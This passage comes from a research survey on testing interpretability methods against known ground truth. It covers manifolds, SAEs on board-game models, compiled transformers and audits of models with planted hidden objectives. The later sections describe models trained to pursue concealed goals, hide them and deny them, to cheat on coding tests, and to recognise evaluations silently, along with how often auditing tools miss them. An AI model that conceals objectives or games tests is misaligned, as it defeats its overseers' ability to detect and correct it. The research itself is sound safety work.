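| Steering towards a corner gives a positive score | 8 of 8 tested | 3 of 3 |
| Mixture coordinates beat the best latent near the corners | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Mixture coordinates beat the best latent in the interior | 4 of 13 | 0 of 3 |

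Neither of the first two rows distinguishes the candidates that Levinson tested from random sets of latents, though both would look like strong support for every candidate if the null clusters were left out. In the steering test, Levinson pushed activations towards a corner and asked another language model whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. The candidates scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the null clusters between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one candidate beat the best null cluster. Each score was the best of nine combinations of method and strength, and taking the best would raise the scores of random clusters too.

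Two candidates passed both versions of the prediction test, so the test supports a claim about at most five candidates. The contrast with the null clusters is also weak. If passing were unrelated to being a candidate, all five clusters that passed would be candidates 29 percent of the time. None of the three null clusters passed, but the true pass rate for random clusters could still be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. The test was also harder for two of the null clusters to pass, because they had about 50 latents each and so had many more chances to contain a single latent that predicts well.

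The p-values look far more impressive, with several below 10⁻¹⁵, but they come from comparing the two predictors on 50 tokens within a single cluster. When the mixture coordinates predict better on all 50, the p-value is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. That calculation assumes the 50 results are independent, and it doesn't measure how often random clusters would do the same.

Tiling can also pass the test near the corners. Suppose that a cluster has three latents, each of which fires on one of three equally common kinds of text, and that no text is a mixture. Suppose also that some token has a log probability of −2 in the first kind, −4 in the second and −6 in the third. The best single latent distinguishes one kind from the other two, which explains 75 percent of the variance in the log probability, while the mixture coordinates distinguish all three and explain 100 percent. A fairer test would let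 the competing predictor use as many latents as there are independent coordinates.

This matters for the candidate with the highest steering score, which Levinson highlights as the only one where prediction and steering agree. Levinson reads its corners as third, first and second person. The mixture coordinates beat the best latent near the corners but not in the interior, and at each corner a single latent supplies at least 97 percent of the cluster's activity, as tiling would produce. Automated descriptions of those three latents mention code, charitable donations and conversational phrases. Levinson calls the overall findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text reliably labeled with the proposed states.

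### Quadratic latents and a supervised alternative

Another approach is to build the curve into the autoencoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that multiply two weighted sums of an activation x:

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x).

Adding such latents can give any quadratic expression, such as x₁² + x₂², which has the same value all the way round a circle centred on the origin. The method assumes that quadratic expressions can describe the important structure. This assumption suits circles and other simple curved surfaces better than a long, twisting curve. A quadratic latent has the same value at x and −x, so it cannot distinguish opposite points on a ring centred on the origin.

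Dooms and Gauderis tested the method on Qwen3 0.6B. Autoencoders trained with different seeds were more than 99 percent similar, but this measure compares their overall reconstructions. The blended variables u and v from the rotation example would also pass, because they reconstruct the data exactly as s₁ and s₂ do. The researchers then inspected about 50 candidate manifolds, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. They displayed the most interesting ones, including a circle for the first digits of a year, and left causal tests for later work.

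*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which requires every example to be labeled with the variable's value, z. An ordinary probe predicts z itself. The Manifold Probe also searches for other functions of z that a linear probe can predict, such as one that is high only in the 1970s when z is a year, and uses them to reconstruct the curve.

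The method assumes that an activation is a sum φ(z) + η, where φ(z) is the point on the curve and η is everything else, and that η is independent of z. The average activation for a value z is then

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η | z],

and independence makes the last term a constant. Without it, the recovered curve can be a blend. Musical styles change over time, for instance, so a curve for the release year of songs might partly represent style.

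Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books. The probe predicted several functions of the release year for held-out titles. Adding points from the curve to the activations made the model more likely to name a year close to the target. This effect was largest around layers 8 and 14 and absent from layer 20 on. The probe is better validated than any of the label-free searches because the release dates are a gold standard.

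### What the trajectory benchmark measured separately

The benchmark of 45 trajectory methods scored a path's shape separately from the cells' positions on it, and included real cells with independent labels. Studies of manifolds in language models have used simulated data, but have rarely scored shape and position separately or used real data with independent labels. Both fields have mostly neglected to test their methods on data that contain no path.

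The closest equivalent is a simulation in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about vision models. The paper's method groups directions into blocks and switches whole blocks on or off. On sums of known manifolds, the three versions of the method reproduced between 93 and 97 percent of each manifold's variance, compared with 99 percent for an oracle and about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. This is a well-designed comparison, but explained variance does not measure shape. If a method replaced a ring with seven separate points, each at the average position of one seventh of the ring, it would explain

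(sin(π/7)/(π/7))² ≈ 0.93

of the variance without a loop or any order within the seven parts.

Steering does not measure shape well either. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods of representing concepts such as animals, countries and years. They replaced part of an activation with a point sampled from each representation and scored the text that the model then generated. Representations with an offset, the average activation for the concept, did better than those without one, and the offset accounted for most of the advantage. A method could therefore steer well because it found the right region, even if it got the shape within that region wrong.

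*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies quantities that arise in two-digit addition and multiplication. It tests separately whether a quantity is decodable, what shape it forms, whether that shape remains after removing related quantities, and whether the output depends on it. The method names a shape, such as a circle, only if that shape fits much better than a smooth, non-repeating curve. Of 1,330 combinations of quantity, model, layer and preprocessing, 81 percent had a shape that seemed to come from a related quantity, and only 46 combinations met all four criteria. A shape discovered without labels could also come from a related quantity, but this method cannot make such discoveries because it needs the quantity's values.

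Other work supplies parts of a better test. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes topology, such as the number of loops, from geometry, such as distances. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, uses a rolled-up sheet as a negative control because it is curved but has no loop. None of these studies both scores label-free methods separately on topology, order and spacing and includes data with no manifold.

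### A test with a line, a ring and a fork

Such a test could use three simulated shapes: a line, a ring, and a fork with one trunk and two branches. Each would bend through several dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. Every activation would combine a point from one of the shapes with about 20 ordinary features, each with its own direction. Like SynthSAEBench, this design builds in the assumption that features add together.

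The methods would receive only the activations. Each would return a network and a position in it for every activation, as in the trajectory benchmark, or report that it found nothing. If a method returned a group of latents, a fixed program would build the network from that group's part of the activation. In an oracle test, the same program would receive the shape's true contribution, to show how many of the errors came from the program.

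Three scores would then measure different things:

- **Topology.** The answer should have the right number of ends, branching points and loops. A line has two ends, a ring has one loop, and a fork has three ends and one branching point. Counting loops alone would not distinguish the line from the fork.
- **Order.** For any three points on the same path, the correct one should lie between the other two. On a ring, the equivalent question needs four points: which two of them separate the other two? Random guessing scores a third in either case.
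- **Spacing.** For each pair of true neighbours, the program divides the recovered distance by the total for all such pairs, and does the same with the true distances. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences.

The table shows how four wrong answers would score. The points in each true shape are evenly spaced, and the fork has two points on the trunk and two on each branch.

| True shape | Answer | Topology | Order | Spacing |
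|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of eight points | A line, made by cutting the ring | Wrong | 1 | 0.63 |
| Fork of six points | A line, made by merging the branches | Wrong | 0.50 | 1 |
| Line of five points from 0 to 1 | A line with each position squared | Right | 1 | 0.75 |
| Line of five points | A line with the second and fourth points swapped | Right | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The last two answers have the same topology and spacing scores, and only the order score shows that the points in one of them are mixed up. The merged fork gets a perfect spacing score because every pair of neighbours is still one step apart.

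Two kinds of null data would test for false discoveries. The first would replace each shape with a Gaussian cloud of the same mean and covariance, to catch methods that treat any low-dimensional structure as a curve. The second would consist of points in seven categories, all equally far apart, so any circular order a method reported would be false. A method would need to report nothing on 59 null datasets in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 5 percent.

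## Trained models whose internal variables are known

Trained networks in which researchers know some of the internal variables fall between simulated activations and ordinary language models. In some of these networks, researchers know the variables from the task. In others, they built or trained the network to contain a variable they chose, then checked whether a method could find it.

### Boards the model never sees

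Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested SAEs on two small transformers that predict moves in board games. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The game records list only the moves, but replaying them gives the exact position, and with it the value of variables such as whether there is a white knight on f3. Chess has 768 of these variables (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128.

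Researchers can know the state of the board even if the model does not represent it. Two results are evidence that the chess model does: it predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and probes trained with labels can read nearly the whole board from its activations.

The team scored the SAEs in two ways. *Coverage* takes the F1 score of the latent that best detects each board property and averages these scores across properties. *Board reconstruction* uses one set of games to select the latents that correctly indicate some property at least 95 percent of the time, then uses them together to fill in the boards of other games.

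| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is a null control, and both scores pass it easily. Automated interpretability often failed the same control on language models.

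Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage when several latents share a property. Suppose three latents each fire only on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5, but together they detect every such knight. A researcher can use the boards to combine the three, but may never realise that they belong together if the boards aren't available.

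The table also shows the best results from more than 500 SAEs per game. The team could identify these only because it had the board states. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual proxy metrics, but the larger ones had better board scores.

Even with exact ground truth, the researchers had to choose the right variables to test for. The latents usually represented pieces relative to the player about to move, as "my king" rather than "the white king". The researchers therefore used only activations from just before white's move, when the two descriptions coincide. Otherwise, good latents would have scored badly at half the positions.

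### Two names in a sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied a narrow grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The three relevant facts are the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. Earlier research had traced the attention heads that use these facts.

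The team first built a dictionary with labels. The direction for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

overall average + u(repeated name) + u(other name) + u(order).

The researchers changed one fact by subtracting its direction and adding another. They compared each edit with replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence in which the fact was different. The two changes led to the same next word more than 80 percent of the time at every stage they tested. This shows that a good sparse dictionary for the task exists, so an SAE's failure cannot be due to the lack of one.

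An SAE might divide the task into different concepts and still be useful. Makelov and colleagues therefore let a search algorithm choose which latents to add or remove, regardless of their apparent meaning. With SAEs trained on sentences from the task, these edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that was not repeated, but they required more latents than edits with the labelled dictionary. SAEs trained on web text often required at least 32 changes, and some of those edits replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed.

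Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task sentences with their directions frozen at random. These controls did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the web-text SAEs. This is a poor result for web-text SAEs, the type researchers normally use, although the team did not tune its SAEs thoroughly. Many web-text latents still had clear meanings that matched the known roles of the attention heads, so a latent that is easy to describe may be little use for control.

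In one attention head, both names affected the output about equally, yet across a wide range of training settings the task SAEs learned many latents for the non-repeated names and few for the repeated ones. The directions for the non-repeated names were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs began to learn latents for the repeated names. The researchers call this *feature occlusion*. It resembles the experiment in which "Banana" displaced the sentiment of a film review, except that nobody planted the distractor and the difference in size was small. A variable that influences a model's output could therefore have no latent of its own because a slightly larger variable is present in the same activations.

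### Transformers that run a known program

Researchers can be surer of a network's variables if they write its algorithm themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled network records whether each token is an x, then averages the results, and it stores each variable in its own dimensions.

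Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and no features share dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUROC of 1 for an SAE-based method that identifies which attention components take part in four compiled programs. A component counted as taking part if it wrote anything substantial to the activations. The method therefore only had to separate these components from ones that wrote almost nothing, and did not have to recover the program's variables.

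Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original network. The original represented the target position with a separate on-off unit for each possible position, while the compressed network seems to have stored it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, and a method that correctly recovered this number might have scored badly against the program. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation.

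Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. They used *interchange interventions*, which run a network on one input but replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose a network computes the fraction of tokens that are x, and one component should record which tokens are x. If that component's activation is swapped for the one from a different text, the network should output the fraction for that other text. Training rewards the network for matching the algorithm's answer after each swap. It also penalises any change in the output after swaps in components that the algorithm doesn't use. Without this penalty, those components often did some of the computation.

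The main 16 networks passed both kinds of check every time on held-out inputs. But when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some supposedly irrelevant components did affect the output. They note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but acknowledge that the known algorithms may not describe the networks entirely accurately.

The training may also have influenced which interpretability methods looked best. ACDC, which finds important connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison had found them about equal. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were unusually small in these networks, perhaps because of how the team had trained them. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features to need superposition.

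*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a more direct test. It uses a network in which the output of each MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) is by design a sum of a few known directions. It compares an SAE, which learns to reconstruct the layer's output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the layer's input. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 52.6 percent higher for the transcoder than for the SAE. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the SAE's average must have been below about 0.66 (1/1.526), even though the layer's output was a sum of a few directions, as SAEs assume.

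### Looking for a hidden objective

For alignment, the most relevant planted variable is an objective that a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, even when this did not serve the user. They planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described such behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

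*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting SAE features helped teams identify the objective. But SAEs were one of several techniques, including searching the training data, so the number of successful teams does not show how much SAEs added to the others. The same people also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit with a different tool each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess to the behaviour,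 which gave 56 models.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives average success rates over 16 audits of each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue without chat formatting | 58.0% |
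| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write the prompts, and none uses the internals of the model under investigation. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty made the agent's investigations worse because the steered models often output false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then pursued.

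SAEs helped in some cases. When one model had been trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, after seeing latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But prompting tools that force a reply's opening or leave out the chat format each succeeded in 15 of 16. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that an agent may fail to reach the right hypothesis even when a tool provides the right evidence.

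The success rates measure only how often the agent finds a planted behaviour. The agent must make ten guesses every time, so it cannot report that a model has none. Testing for false alarms would require models without a planted behaviour and an agent that can report finding none.

### Models that cannot explain themselves

An interpretability tool may seem useful only because it prompts a model to reveal what an ordinary question would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to prevent this. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car using one to four of the ten facts in its prompt. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

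An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, together with the output of one tool, and tried to predict its other decisions. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can help. If I is the information that the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond the examples, the model's explanation and the new input, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

√(I/2).

I is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.005 nats could therefore raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

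When the models' explanations of their own behavior were true, asking for those explanations worked at least as well as any tool that used the models' internals. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the output, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Much of the output from SAEs and several other tools reflected which facts the prompt contained rather than which facts affected the model's decision.

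These results may somewhat understate how well SAEs can work. Both AuditBench and Pando used public SAEs made for the original models. If the later training created a new variable, those SAEs may have no latent for it. An SAE trained on the altered model might do better.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Mallen and colleagues' research on quirky models left open whether planted errors resemble natural deception. The newer studies show that the way researchers plant a behaviour can determine whether a tool finds it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

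A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, which could explain such differences. Szablewski and colleagues therefore planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The quirks still varied greatly in how easily the team's tools could detect them. They were often harder to detect when the team mixed them into one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise. They were harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results.

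Planting can also damage a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the general conversation scores of 80 of the Pando models had fallen to about 86 percent of the original model's. They retrained all 80 on the same rules with a gentler method. Models whose general abilities recovered more also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words. Narrow training can thus make a tool look better than it is, by leaving conspicuous traces that make a behaviour easy to find, or worse than it is, by harming the model.

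One way to avoid planting is to study behaviours that nobody intended. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of these from ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers changed two parameter names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

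An AI agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change a behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from a tool. Neither SAEs nor two newer tools that describe activations in words improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after an AI model had spent a night trying to improve how each tool was used.

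Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that occurs nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything that doesn't fit. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, like the name "max", so an auditor would expect to see it in the activations. The agent needs to know that the name causes the error, but the tools' output almost never included such a connection.

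The two kinds of test also involve different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A hidden objective has to be discovered, whereas the agent here already knew both the behaviour and the proposed cause. SAEs might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. But when the researchers looked at four published cases in which one of the newer tools had done this, Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone.

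### Thirty successes out of thirty

Suppose that a method eventually finds the planted variable in all of 30 test models. If it misses a fraction m of such cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − m)³⁰.

A method that misses about 9.5 percent of cases has a 5 percent chance of missing none in 30. So at 95 percent confidence, a perfect record in 30 cases is still compatible with missing nearly one case in ten. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 cases without a miss.

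A perfect score limits the miss rate less tightly when the test cases are related. The 56 AuditBench models contain only 14 behaviours, each in four versions. A perfect score on all 56 would limit the miss rate to about 5 percent if the models were independent cases. But if a tool that finds one version always finds the other three, there are only 14 independent cases, and the limit is about 19 percent.

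Testing a method on more cases of one kind cannot show how often it misses cases of another kind. In AuditBench, the best prompting tool found 87 percent of the behaviours in models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. In models that were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Someone who had tested only the first group would have badly misjudged how well the tools work on the second, and nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble more.

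### Internal evidence in system cards

AI developers already use interpretability tools to study questions they cannot check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, give examples from the company's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test or is reasoning about how its answer will be graded without saying so. It also looks for negative emotions that the model does not express.

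No ground truth exists for these questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that the cards are mostly cautious about how far to trust the tools, which is appropriate. In their own experiment, meant as a substitute, they ask the same kind of question about behaviours whose causes researchers can check. The tools showed no benefit there, which is a reason for caution about the harder cases but not proof that the tools fail on them.

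Awareness of being tested is especially difficult to validate because tests often look different from ordinary requests. A latent that fires on tests might represent the model's conclusion that it is being tested, or it might respond to invented company names and implausibly convenient evidence. Either kind of latent would fire on an artificial-looking test. But if a real request happens to look staged and the model has good evidence that it is real, only the second kind should fire. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that other researchers have trained a model to be aware of evaluations, and a developer could use models like that to measure how often a tool misses such awareness.

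The miss rate matters most when no such latent fires. The developer may then conclude that the model behaved well because it is well aligned, when in fact it had recognised the test and the SAE had no latent for recognising tests.
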